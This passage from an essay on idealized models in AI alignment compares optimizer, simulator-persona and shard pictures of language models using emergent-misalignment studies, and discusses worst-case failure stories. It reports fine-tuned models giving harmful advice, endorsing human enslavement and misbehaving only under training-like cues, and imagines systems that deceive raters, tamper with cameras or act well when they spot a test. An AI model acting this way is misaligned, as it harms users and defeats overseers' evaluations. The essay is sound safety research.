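Veit (2020), in *Model Pluralism*, defends the use of several models more strongly than Weisberg does, but denies that it is a separate kind of idealization. Almost everyone accepts that different phenomena need different models, and that different aspects of one phenomenon may need them too. Moderate pluralists add that some aspects need several models each. Veit holds that almost every aspect does, for almost any scientific goal. If he is right, a category defined by the use of several models covers nearly all of science, and placing a model in it does not show what that model distorts.

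Veit compares a scientist to a handyman who mends a sink with several tools, none of them made for sinks, and keeps the tools he didn't use. Veit also argues that if one model in a set predicts a catastrophe, policymakers shouldn't ignore it merely because other models have done better on average.

Walmsley and Veit seem right about the classification. Each distortion belongs to a particular model and needs its own reason, however many other models there are. But anyone who relies on a collection of models also needs a reason for doing so, whatever philosophers call this practice, even if other people built the models. For example, a forecaster can deliberately use an ensemble even if each builder wanted their own model to be the only one.

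### When agreement counts for little

Suppose a theorist thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that some claim about future AI systems is true. She has three models, each of which would imply the claim with probability 0.9 if it is true and 0.3 if it is false. If the models are independent, all three will imply a true claim with probability 0.9³ = 0.729 and a false one with probability 0.3³ = 0.027. After seeing them agree, she should put the probability of the claim at

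(0.2 × 0.729) / (0.2 × 0.729 + 0.8 × 0.027) ≈ 0.87.

Now suppose there is an even chance that the models share an assumption that forces all three to imply the claim, whether or not it is true. The probability of agreement becomes 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.729 = 0.8645 if the claim is true and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.027 = 0.5135 if it is false. These are so close together that her probability rises only to about 30 per cent. Even a small suspicion of this kind is costly:

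| Chance that a shared assumption forces the result | Probability of the claim after three models agree |
| --- | --- |
| 0% | 87% |
| 10% | 60% |
| 50% | 30% |
| 100% | 20% |

Collecting more models of the same sort doesn't help. If there is an even chance that the models share an assumption, agreement among ten of them gives her a probability of about 25 per cent that the claim is true, which is lower than with three. Ten independent models would all imply even a true claim only about a third of the time, so unanimity suggests that the models agree because of the shared assumption. She would do much better to replace one of her three models with one that lacks the assumption. If that model also implies the claim, her probability rises to about 55 per cent.

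Several assumptions recur in the models of AIXI, debate, the off-switch game and power-seeking, and any of them could play this part:

- One number, such as a reward, represents everything the system is trying to achieve.
- The system chooses whatever scores best by that number, or nearly so.
- The people involved behave like one person with settled wishes.
- The system's way of choosing stays the same while it acts.

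Not every model makes all four assumptions. Turner and Tadepalli dropped the assumption of optimal choice and still found a tendency to keep options open, which makes their result more valuable than another theorem about optimal agents.

Collections of threat models, or accounts of how AI could cause a catastrophe, raise the same problem. In *Clarifying AI X-risk* (2022), Zachary Kenton and colleagues at DeepMind reviewed published threat models and sorted them by technical cause and by the path from that cause to disaster. The causes included feedback that rewarded the wrong behaviour and goals that a system learnt in training and pursued in new situations where they were no longer wanted. The paths included many systems interacting and a misaligned system seeking power. Kenton and colleagues concluded that alignment researchers may agree more than their disputes suggest, because many of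 the threat models contain similar arguments about the source of the risk.

If the threat models all assume that training produces systems that pursue goals, their agreement about what such systems would do is not evidence for that assumption, so the agreement alone does not show that the arguments are sound.

### Three pictures of a language model

Language models offer a better test, because researchers describe them in ways that conflict openly and can run experiments on them.

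In the optimizer picture, training can produce a network that itself searches for ways to reach a goal, and that goal may differ from the one its designers intended. Evan Hubinger and colleagues described this possibility in *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019). Richard Ngo, Lawrence Chan and Sören Mindermann developed related worries in *The alignment problem from a deep learning perspective* (2024).

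On the simulator picture, a language model has learnt from a vast amount of text to continue a document as its author, or a character in it, would. The pseudonymous writer janus named this picture in the essay *Simulators* (2022). In a recent version, *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that a model learns to simulate many characters in its first phase of training, and that later training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. Users then interact with something like a character in a story. Marks and colleagues write that the machinery simulating the Assistant does not "puppet" it for ends of its own.

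Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed a third picture in *The shard theory of human values* (2022). They suggested that reinforcement builds up many separate drives, each active in situations like those where it earned reward. They wrote mainly about people, but alignment researchers have applied the idea to AI. Turner and other colleagues reported in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) that a small network pursued several goals, depending on context.

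These can't all be complete accounts of the same system. If a language model as a whole is pursuing a goal, it isn't a neutral simulator, and if its drives change with the situation, it has no single goal.

### Training on insecure code

In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues described an effect that can be used to compare the three kinds of idealization. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) restates the result and adds new experiments. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, training it further on 6,000 requests for programming help, each answered with code that contained a security flaw and no warning about it.

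The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code for more than 80 per cent of new programming requests, as expected. But it also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect the researchers call emergent misalignment. When a user said she had had enough of her husband, it suggested hiring a hitman. Across eight test questions, 20 per cent of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original model. The fine-tuned version of the later GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers about 50 per cent of the time. The researchers used GPT-4o to grade the answers for harm and filtered out incoherent ones.

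Models fine-tuned on secure code did not become broadly misaligned. Neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the users in the examples had asked for it, say for a class. Models fine-tuned to stop refusing harmful requests complied with them but didn't show the same broad misalignment. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the broad misalignment depends on the intent the assistant seems to have in the training examples.

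The effect also occurs with training data other than code. The researchers told a model to be "evil and misaligned" and had it continue number sequences, which it often did with numbers such as 666. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o on 14,927 of these examples with the instruction removed. It became misaligned too, most strongly when a test question had the same format as the training data. Similarly, the models fine-tuned on insecure code gave more misaligned answers when they had to reply in Python code, including some models that had seemed unaffected. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which had not been further trained to act as an assistant, also became misaligned.

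### What each picture implies

If fine-tuning had given GPT-4o a hidden goal of harming people, we would expect it to pursue that goal fairly consistently. A competent optimizer would also have reason to hide the goal, but the fine-tuned GPT-4o volunteered that AI systems should enslave humans. Betley and colleagues describe the behaviour as diffuse and "non-goal-directed". This counts against the optimizer picture as an account of GPT-4o, but it is weaker evidence about systems that plan over long periods, which are the systems that people who hold that picture worry about.

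The simulator picture does better. An assistant who hands over flawed code without a warning is probably either careless or malicious, and malicious characters in stories do many other bad things. Fine-tuning on such code should therefore make a malicious Assistant more likely. A teacher who writes flawed code for a class that asked for it isn't malicious, so fine-tuning on that version shouldn't have this effect, and it didn't. The picture sacrifices precision in Levins's sense, since it implies which group should behave worse but not that the figure will be 20 per cent.

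A simple Bayesian version of the persona selection model doesn't match the results. Suppose a language model initially treats a malicious assistant as 1,000 times less likely than a well-meaning one, and a malicious assistant is ten times as likely to supply flawed code without a warning. After three examples of such code, the two are equally likely, and after six, the malicious assistant is 1,000 times more likely. After 6,000, its probability should be almost 1, yet four-fifths of GPT-4o's answers were not misaligned. Defenders can reply that even a malicious assistant would answer many questions normally, or that fine-tuning doesn't follow Bayes' rule. Both replies are reasonable, but each adds an assumption to the persona selection model. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) points out that the persona selection model doesn't predict how coherent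 the new persona will be, or whether that persona can fully explain what the language model does.

If the drives picture is right, misbehaviour should be strongest in situations that resemble the training data. The results for number sequences and Python fit this prediction, and later work adds support. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) tests three remedies: mixing in harmless examples, training on harmless examples afterwards, and inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction to the training examples that accounts for the bad behaviour. Various training setups produced models that gave no misaligned answers on standard tests but still misbehaved when the prompt contained cues from their training. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, in which a model behaved safely on chat-like prompts after standard safety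 training but remained misaligned on tasks where it acted on its own.

The drives picture has more trouble explaining the breadth of the effect, since a drive formed on programming requests should mostly affect programming requests. The examples could have strengthened a more general drive, such as a drive to harm the user, but that is hard to distinguish from a malicious character. MacDiarmid and colleagues also removed the broad misalignment with documents that broke the conceptual link between cheating for reward and being bad. What a model associates with a behaviour therefore seems to affect how far the behaviour spreads, which fits the simulator picture better.

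### Which implications came first

Known results are easy to explain. According to *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026), Betley and colleagues discovered the effect by accident. They report that it surprised even researchers in the field. *Simulators* and shard theory had been public for more than two years by then, so their supporters could have derived the effect beforehand. The surprise suggests that few, if any, had done so. Marks and colleagues published the persona selection model a year after the discovery, so its fit with the original finding isn't a successful prediction.

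Experiments on the networks' internals come closer to a real test. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, studied four models and found that harmful fine-tuning amplifies internal features related to sarcasm, deception and manipulation. By adjusting single features, they made well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62 per cent of the time and returned misaligned models to nearly normal behaviour. They then searched a million web documents for text connected with these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

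That is good evidence that the features have causal power, but Vetter and colleagues identified them by examining what misalignment fine-tuning had changed. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) instead extracts the persona directions before any misaligned model exists, then tests whether adding or removing them changes the outcome, using random directions for comparison. This test could have failed in a way that a search through an already misaligned model could not, so its positive result is stronger evidence.

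Harmful fine-tuning may switch a model from one character to another, or, as *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) suggests, it may damage the model's ability to keep its characters apart. The paper proposes an experiment that could distinguish these explanations. Researchers would fine-tune a model on harmful data while training it to keep answering questionnaires as before when it plays other characters. If the Assistant still turned harmful while the other characters stayed distinct, collapse couldn't be the explanation.

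*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* is more sceptical of persona explanations in general, because they rest on complicated and subjectively defined manipulations of a model's internals. It measures how similarly a model represents different data, to see whether the spread of misbehaviour is surprising given the original model's representations. If a network already represents insecure code and bad medical advice as similar, training on one might affect the other without involving a persona.

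### Deliberate use or mere coexistence?

Contending schools form a mixed strategy only if somebody uses their models together, so Levins seems too generous in calling even their approaches "part of a larger mixed strategy". Climate science had an ensemble of models before anyone had planned one, and alignment research seems to be in a similar position. Most of these papers on emergent misalignment refine or criticize the persona account, and the optimizer and drives pictures hardly appear in them.

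Some researchers seem to take a more deliberate attitude. Marks and colleagues call their account a useful mental model, say they are unsure how complete it is, and want to find out how much it leaves unexplained. *A Case for Model Persona Research* likewise presents personas as an abstraction for predicting how a model will behave in new situations, and defines them loosely as collections of correlated propensities.

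Under that definition, a persona is what Levins called a sufficient parameter, a single high-level quantity that stands in for many details. He warned that one can't recover the details from such a quantity. In his example, someone who knows that an environment is uncertain can't tell from that whether it is patchy, changeable or unproductive. Similarly, a researcher who knows that a model has a malicious persona can't tell from that whether the persona is always present or appears only in reply to certain prompts. A researcher who uses the persona picture therefore needs a second model to fill in those details, and the drives picture is a natural candidate.

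Adam Shimi made a different case for variety in *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022). He argued that the field needs far more conceptual approaches to raise the chance that somebody solves the alignment problem, and that newcomers get feedback and mentorship mostly on a few existing ones. Veit describes a similar argument by the philosopher Philip Kitcher, that having diverse theories divides the labour of finding the right one, and objects that it treats diversity as something to overcome eventually. Shimi may well be right about how to organize research, but his argument doesn't require anyone to use two models at once. *For a Pluralism of Climate Modelling Strategies* (2024) makes the stronger case for climate science, arguing that policymakers would be better informed if funding were spread more equitably across several kinds of climate model.

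### What a deliberate user has to state

Someone who keeps several incompatible models on purpose should be able to state what each is for, where it fails, and how she will settle conflicts between them. For the pictures of language models, a first attempt might look like this:

| Picture | What it is for | Where it fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Optimizer | Working out how a system that plans over long periods might protect a goal, including by hiding it | Open and erratic misbehaviour like GPT-4o's |
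| Simulator of characters | Guessing how the effects of training on one kind of example will spread | How consistent the resulting character is, and when it appears |
| Context-dependent drives | Choosing the situations in which to test a system | Why narrow training has such broad effects |

Checking is hardest when the pictures conflict. Suppose a fine-tuned model gives no harmful answers to the standard questions. Someone who relies on the simulator picture may conclude that its Assistant is well-meaning. On the drives picture, testers should first try prompts that resemble the training data. On the optimizer picture, the model may be behaving well because it has recognised a test. A researcher who plans to use "whichever picture fits" can explain any outcome afterwards, so she needs to set a rule for choosing between them beforehand.

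The rule can depend on the decision. If she is choosing which experiment to run next, she might favour the picture that has best predicted new results. If she is deciding whether to release the model, a mistake could be much more harmful, and she could require the model to pass the tests each picture calls for. The models in *Conditional misalignment* that gave no misaligned answers on standard tests would have failed the test the drives picture calls for.

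## Models built for worst cases, ideals and possibility proofs

Alignment theorists often prepare for the worst case, whether or not they think it likely. A developer does the same by refusing to release a language model until it has passed the tests required under every rival picture, in case the least convenient one is right. None of Weisberg's three kinds of idealization covers this purpose. A theorist may include an all-powerful liar in her model without planning to remove him later, claiming that weaker liars behave the same way, or needing a second model. Weisberg's classification also leaves out models of how an agent ought to act, and models that show only that something is possible or impossible.

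### Looking for a way to fail

*My research methodology* (Christiano, 2021) calls an AI system egregiously misaligned if it strategically deceives people and resists their attempts to correct it. Most ideas for preventing this depend on facts nobody knows yet, such as what large neural networks learn and how they generalize. Christiano would rather find a training method that works however those facts turn out. He alternates between proposing a method and trying to tell a plausible story in which it produces an egregiously misaligned system or can't compete with less careful methods, and he rejects the method if he finds even one such story.

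In Christiano's simplest example, an AI system predicts what a set of cameras will show after various actions. People rate the predicted videos, and the system searches for plans whose videos they would rate highly. In the failure story, the system understands the world better than the raters do. It finds a plan to gain influence in ways they can't see, use that influence to tamper with the cameras, and show them a fiction that looks better than any real future could. Christiano thinks this is pretty likely eventually but far from certain. For him to reject the method, the story only has to be consistent with what he knows about the world.

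Stories can turn out to be impossible. In one, an AI system predicts its data by simulating the world atom by atom, so it gains nothing by learning how atoms relate to the things people care about. Christiano noticed that this couldn't happen, because the computer would have to simulate itself. He still kept the objection, because the same problem arose when the system used a coarser model that people would still find alien. If every method he can think of fails, he re-examines the stories and may add an explicit assumption about the world that rules some of them out.

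Christiano admits that real networks don't simulate atoms, but argues that a method that fails when a system's thinking is simple will probably also fail when it is complicated. This is a good reason to reject methods that fail in simple cases, but not to trust a method that works in them. Christiano grants that such a method might still fail in complicated cases, which he would examine next.

A failure story therefore describes how a method could fail, without predicting that it will. People might use the camera method for years without trouble, and Christiano would still have been right to look for something better. For a method that survives, he hopes at best for convincing arguments and some years in which people try and fail to find a plausible failure story; he does not expect a proof of safety. He put the chance of finding a method that looks this good at 25 to 50 per cent.

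How strict this test is depends on which stories count as plausible. When Rohin Shah asked about this in the comments, Christiano answered that he treats a story as plausible until someone shows it isn't. Another commenter pointed out that a loose standard means worrying about everything that is physically possible, while a strict one leads back to worrying about the most likely failures. Christiano saw no need for a sharp line. But anyone who later relies on a surviving method will need to know roughly where the line was, because the method has been tested only against the stories its critics took seriously.

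### Six reasons to assume the worst

People who assume the worst don't all do so for Christiano's reason. Shlegeris (2021), in *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, distinguishes six reasons and argues that researchers often confuse them. For most of them he gives a different answer to the complaint that a scenario is far-fetched, so a critic needs different objections too:

| Reason for assuming the worst | What a critic would have to show |
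| --- | --- |
| An adversary is searching for the most harmful action | Nobody is searching, or harmful actions don't exist or are too hard to find |
| Most of the possibilities are bad | Bad possibilities are rarer than claimed |
| A solution to the hardest case will also work in easier ones | The hardest case has no solution |
| Extra work does the most good in worlds that are worse than expected | The chance of catastrophe is already above one half, or enough people are doing that work |
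| Many unlikely failures add up | They are still unlikely when taken together |
| People are usually too optimistic about plans | Past plans of this type went about as well as people expected |

The first two are the easiest to mix up, and Shlegeris says he did so himself until shortly before writing the essay. Suppose reviewers catch 99 per cent of harmful plans. If plans are harmful only by accident, one harmful plan in a hundred gets past them. But a system whose goal is to do harm, and that can guess which plans the reviewers miss, will propose only those, so the reviewers offer almost no protection. The training process is different because it isn't aimed at producing a harmful system. If half of the systems it might produce were safe, developers would have an even chance of getting a safe one.

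The argument about extra work depends on a calculation in which Shlegeris supposes that the chance of success rises along an S-shaped logistic curve as alignment research progresses. A little progress then changes that chance in proportion to p(1 − p), where p is the chance of catastrophe. This product is 0.25 when p is 50 per cent and about 0.01 when p is 1 or 99 per cent, so the same progress raises the chance of success about 25 times as much at 50 per cent as at either extreme. A researcher who thinks catastrophe unlikely should therefore prepare for worlds that are worse than she expects. If she thinks it very likely, she should prepare for worlds that are better than she expects, and the calculation counts against assuming the worst.

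Many unlikely failures can together make failure likely. If a project can fail in 100 independent ways, each with a 1 per cent chance, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent.

Mary Phuong suggested to Shlegeris that some of these are reasons to believe things will go badly, while others are reasons to work on the cases in which they do. A reader needs to know which kind is meant before treating a worst-case model as a prediction.

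### Is the real case inside the assumed class?

Cryptographers assume that an eavesdropper reads every message, although usually nobody is listening. A method that protects messages under that assumption also protects them when the eavesdropper reads only a few. This kind of reasoning works only if the real case is among the cases the model covers.

Suppose designers can't measure how good a policy (a way of choosing actions) is, so they score policies with a proxy. Values run from 0 to 1, and each policy's score is within 0.1 of its true value. The system adopts the policy with the highest score. That policy's true value is at least its score minus 0.1, and its score is at least the best policy's true value minus 0.1. The adopted policy is therefore at most 0.2 worse than the best one, however many policies there are and whichever ones are scored wrongly.

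Suppose instead that 0.1 is only the average error and that the largest is 0.6. By the same argument, the guarantee weakens to 1.2, which is useless on a scale from 0 to 1. For example, one policy in a thousand might be worth 0.3 but score 0.9, while the proxy's error on every other policy is just under 0.1. If the best policy is worth 0.75, it scores less than 0.85, so the system adopts the policy worth 0.3 and the designers lose 0.45. The system makes this mistake every time because it looks for the highest score, whereas a random choice would land on that policy only once in a thousand times.

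Checking a random sample does not establish that the proxy is in the safe class. If the designers check 1,000 random policies and find no error above 0.1, they can be 95 per cent confident only that fewer than about 3 policies in 1,000 have larger errors. If the system can search a million policies, about 3,000 could still have larger errors, any one of which is enough to mislead it.

In *Epistemological Vigilance for Alignment* (2022), Adam Shimi warns against assuming a bound on what an AI system can do just because the bound makes a proof possible. Engineers usually know roughly what load a bridge must carry, and cryptographers assume that attackers have limited computing time. Alignment researchers have no comparable bound for future AI systems, apart from the laws of physics. Shimi calls solving a bounded version of the problem and hoping the bound will hold "not an argument, just a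 wish". He would accept solving the problem without a bound, finding a bound that real systems obey, or enforcing one.

In the proxy example, the designers could look for a way of choosing policies that does well however wrong the proxy is. They could also try to prove that the proxy's error never exceeds 0.1 on any policy the system could find. Or they could let the system choose only from fifty policies that people have examined thoroughly, which would enforce the bound but might exclude the best policies. Shimi thinks bounded models are still useful as long as they are a step towards one of these approaches.

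Shimi also warns that a capable system may exploit something the modeller left out. Attackers have recovered secrets by measuring a processor's power consumption, which the designers' mathematical models did not include. A guarantee against every move in the model may therefore fail against a real adversary that has other moves.

Assuming a wider class, the obvious remedy, can make the problem impossible. A researcher who had written a doctoral thesis on such methods commented on *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* that most worst-case assumptions could be expected to do this. If an adversary can choose the right answers to all future questions after seeing what a program has learnt, no program can answer them well. Another commenter replied that some goals still make sense in the worst case, and hoped that not being deliberately killed by one's robot was among them. His example was low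 regret, which means doing nearly as well as the best of some set of strategies would have done.

A worst-case theorist therefore wants a class of systems wide enough to include the real one but narrow enough for a solution to exist. This also determines which distortions she can keep. In some debate proofs, the dishonest debater has unlimited computing power, and that assumption can stay because any real dishonest debater is weaker. Giving the honest debater unlimited power made the problem easier than the real one, so that assumption had to be removed.

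### Ideals for agents that cannot reach them

Normative models specify how an agent ought to reason or choose, so they shouldn't be judged by how accurately they describe what agents do. If people prefer tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea, that doesn't refute a theory on which preferences shouldn't be circular.

But normative models also contain idealizations, which readers have to separate from the norms. Colyvan (2013), in *Idealisations in normative models*, argues that many so-called norms of rationality are only idealizations that make the theorist's work easier, much as physicists treat fluids as incompressible. For example, many Bayesian models give the agent an exact probability for every claim. Exact probabilities may be part of good reasoning, or they may just simplify the equations. Roussos (2021), in *Normative Formal Epistemology as Modelling*, also treats formal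 epistemology as modelling. But he holds that theorists have normative reasons for some idealizations, such as the assumption that someone who thinks rain is more likely than snow, and snow more likely than hail, also thinks rain is more likely than hail.

A real agent has reason to imitate an ideal only if getting closer to it is an improvement. In *The End of Decision Theory*, Weatherson thinks that people shouldn't try to be more like ideal deciders, because much of what ideal deciders do makes sense only given how they differ from us. On his view, decision theorists describe ideal deciders to explain real behaviour, which would make their models descriptive after all.

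A simple calculation supports Weatherson's warning. Suppose an agent can examine any number of options, whose values are spread evenly between 0 and 100, and then take the best. If it examines n of them, the best is worth 100n/(n + 1) on average. An ideal agent examines options for free, so for it more is always better. Now suppose that each examination uses up 1 point of value:

| Options examined | Average value of the best | Average value after the effort |
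| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50 | 49 |
| 9 | 90 | 81 |
| 30 | 96.8 | 66.8 |
| 99 | 99 | 0 |

Examining more options, as the ideal agent does, helps the limited agent up to nine options and hurts it after that. The limited agent does better still if it takes the first option worth more than about 86, a rule that an ideal agent would never need. It then examines seven options on average and ends up with about 86 points. This rule is a version of Herbert Simon's satisficing, one of several standards for limited agents that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* covers.

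In alignment, it also matters who benefits from the improvement. In the proxy example, a system that compared only ten random policies out of the thousand would encounter the bad one 1% of the time, whereas a system that compares them all always adopts it. The second system is closer to the ideal maximizer and scores higher on the proxy, but if most of the other policies are nearly as good as the best, the designers are better off with the first. So even if perfect agents maximize expected utility, it doesn't follow that designers should build machines that come as close to this as possible.

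Sometimes the ideal itself is in doubt. Alexander (2012), in *Why the angels cannot choose*, shows that under one arguably natural set of constraints, an ideal rational agent must be indifferent among whole families of goods and so can't choose between them. This gives some support to Ngo's suspicion that "perfect rationality" may be an empty phrase, though a theorist could instead reject one of the constraints.

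### Proofs that need one case, and proofs that need them all

Animals of the same species often settle a contest with displays and threats instead of fighting to the death. This puzzled biologists, because natural selection among individuals seemed to favour the fiercest fighters. Many concluded that restraint had evolved for the good of the species. In 1973, John Maynard Smith and George Price asked whether selection among individuals could be enough to explain it.

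In the simplest version of their Hawk-Dove game, animals meet in pairs to compete for something worth V. Hawks fight until they win or are injured, and an injury reduces fitness by C. Doves retreat from hawks and share with other doves. When two hawks meet, each has an even chance of winning or being injured, so each gets (V − C)/2 on average. Suppose V is 4, C is 10 and 40 per cent of the animals are hawks. A hawk then gets 0.4 × (−3) + 0.6 × 4 = 1.2, and a dove gets 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. Doves would do better than hawks if there were more hawks, and worse if there were fewer. The share of hawks therefore settles at V/C, and most of the animals show restraint even though selection acts only on individuals.

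The game makes several assumptions that are false of the animals in question, including an infinite population, asexual reproduction and random pairing. *Hypothetical Pattern Idealization and Explanatory Models* (Rohwer and Rice 2013) argues that none of Weisberg's kinds of idealization accounts for these distortions. Maynard Smith and Price needed only one model. Removing the distortions would not have helped them, because the puzzle concerned many very different species and a realistic model of one would have been less relevant to the others. They also did not claim to have isolated the causes at work in any real population, since the process in the model does not occur in any of them.

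Rohwer and Rice call this hypothetical-pattern idealization. The modeller invents a situation to show how a general pattern could arise, without claiming it did arise that way in any particular case. They add that such a model can be explanatory without being an explanation. Biologists who understand the game know that restraint is compatible with individual selection, which helps them look for the actual causes.

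A possibility proof needs only one case. That case must be possible in the relevant sense, but it doesn't matter much whether other models agree. Rohwer and Rice accept that the model needs some connection to the real world, but think that no single connection is right for every purpose. An alignment theorist who shows that a machine with unlimited memory could deceive its overseers has shown that deception is consistent with her definitions. To worry an engineer, she would have to show the same for a machine that somebody could build. Possibility proofs therefore become more useful as the example becomes more realistic.

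Even an odd example can refute a general claim, as long as it satisfies the claim's assumptions. Garber and colleagues' file-deleting robot refutes the claim that uncertain robots always defer to rational people, no matter how rare such robots would be.

An impossibility proof covers all systems that meet its assumptions, and only those, so dropping an assumption makes it stronger. Li and colleagues proved that nobody can do substantially better than their debate protocol if human judgement is a black box, but a designer who knows more about how people judge isn't bound by that limit. Similarly, Löb's theorem is a bigger obstacle for agents that act only on proofs than for agents that work with probabilities.

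No general method can determine which programs will ever stop, but programmers can still prove that a particular program does, and they can restrict themselves to programs for which this is easy. A proof that no method can verify the safety of every possible AI system would leave designers the same two options. Christiano would also count a convincing general explanation of why his search must fail as a success, partly because it might show which extra assumption a working method needs.

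### Can the distortions be separated at all?

Adding purposes to Weisberg's list doesn't really challenge it, since he never claimed that the list was complete, as Rohwer and Rice point out. One of them later raised a more serious problem. Collin Rice (2018), in *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality*, rejects what he calls the standard view, that a good model consists of an accurate part that does the explaining and a distorted part that does no harm. (He is not the Rice of Rice and Manheim.)

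One of his examples is a model in which physicists represent a fluid as points that hop around a hexagonal grid. The points can move in only six directions and turn by 60 degrees when they collide. Real fluids are nothing like this, yet the model reproduces many features of how fluids flow. The model seems to have no accurate part that could be separated from the rest.

A second example is a model of eiders, sea ducks that dive for mussels in the Arctic. They often dive most at the start and end of the foraging period, when strong currents make diving least profitable. Biologists divided the 372-minute tidal cycle into one-minute steps and calculated when a duck should dive, rest on the water or climb onto the ice to gain the most energy overall. The best schedule, which accounted for the time mussels take to digest, matched the ducks' behaviour better than simpler models did. But such models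 typically assume an infinite population, offspring identical to their parents and selection for energy alone. These assumptions misrepresent natural selection, the cause that is supposed to explain the behaviour.

Rice concludes that modellers often distort a whole system to use mathematics that would not otherwise apply. He thinks they can sometimes justify this by universality, which means that systems with very different parts can behave alike on a large scale. If a model and a real system belong to the same universality class, modellers can use the model to learn what the large-scale behaviour depends on, even if it misrepresents every part.

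Angela Potochnik describes idealizations in science as "rampant and unchecked" in *Idealization and the Limits of Science* (2014). Scientists make little effort to remove or control them, which she thinks is fine because false assumptions help people understand. According to a review of her book *Idealization and the Aims of Science* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she holds that removing all idealizations would not improve science. In a 2018 talk, *Idealization and Many Aims*, she said that researchers may even idealize difference-makers that are unimportant to their immediate interests. *Abandoning Veritism* puts the burden of proof on philosophers who require explanations to be true.

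If Rice and Potochnik are right, a reader can't always assess a paper's distortions one at a time. The power-seeking theorems, for example, count the outcomes that an action keeps open, and that count depends on how the theorist divides the world into states. Removing the division would also remove the core factor that the reader wanted to test.

The best reply on Weisberg's behalf is that he classified modellers' reasons for idealizing, not the parts of their models. A theorist who can't separate the distortions in her model still had some reason for accepting them together, and we can still ask what kind of reason it was. Rice himself urges philosophers to look at modellers' original reasons for introducing their idealizations. He objects to giving all idealizations a single justification, which Weisberg never did.

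Potochnik's point about immediate interests also applies to this reply. A researcher asking whether debate can work despite obfuscated arguments may assume a perfect judge, even though she knows that judges' mistakes make a difference. The assumption is reasonable for her question, but not when someone cites her theorem as evidence that debate would be safe in practice.

The reply doesn't work for every minimalist claim. If a theorist can't vary the doubtful assumptions while keeping the core factor, she has to show that they are harmless in another way, either by reaching the same result in a framework that works quite differently or by comparing her model as a whole with real systems. Rice's own examples have passed the second test. Physicists can compare the grid model with measured flows, and the biologists compared their schedule with ducks they had watched. Scientists in such fields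 can leave many idealizations unchecked because they can use observations to detect a misleading model. Alignment theorists often have no such observations, so they have less justification for leaving theirs unchecked.

A reader listing the distortions in an alignment paper should group assumptions that must be kept or dropped together, and look for one reason and one test for the whole group. AIXI's unlimited computing power and its prior over all programs belong in one group because no bounded agent could use that prior. The assumption that its reward is given can be listed separately, since theorists have replaced the reward with other goals and kept the rest of the definition.
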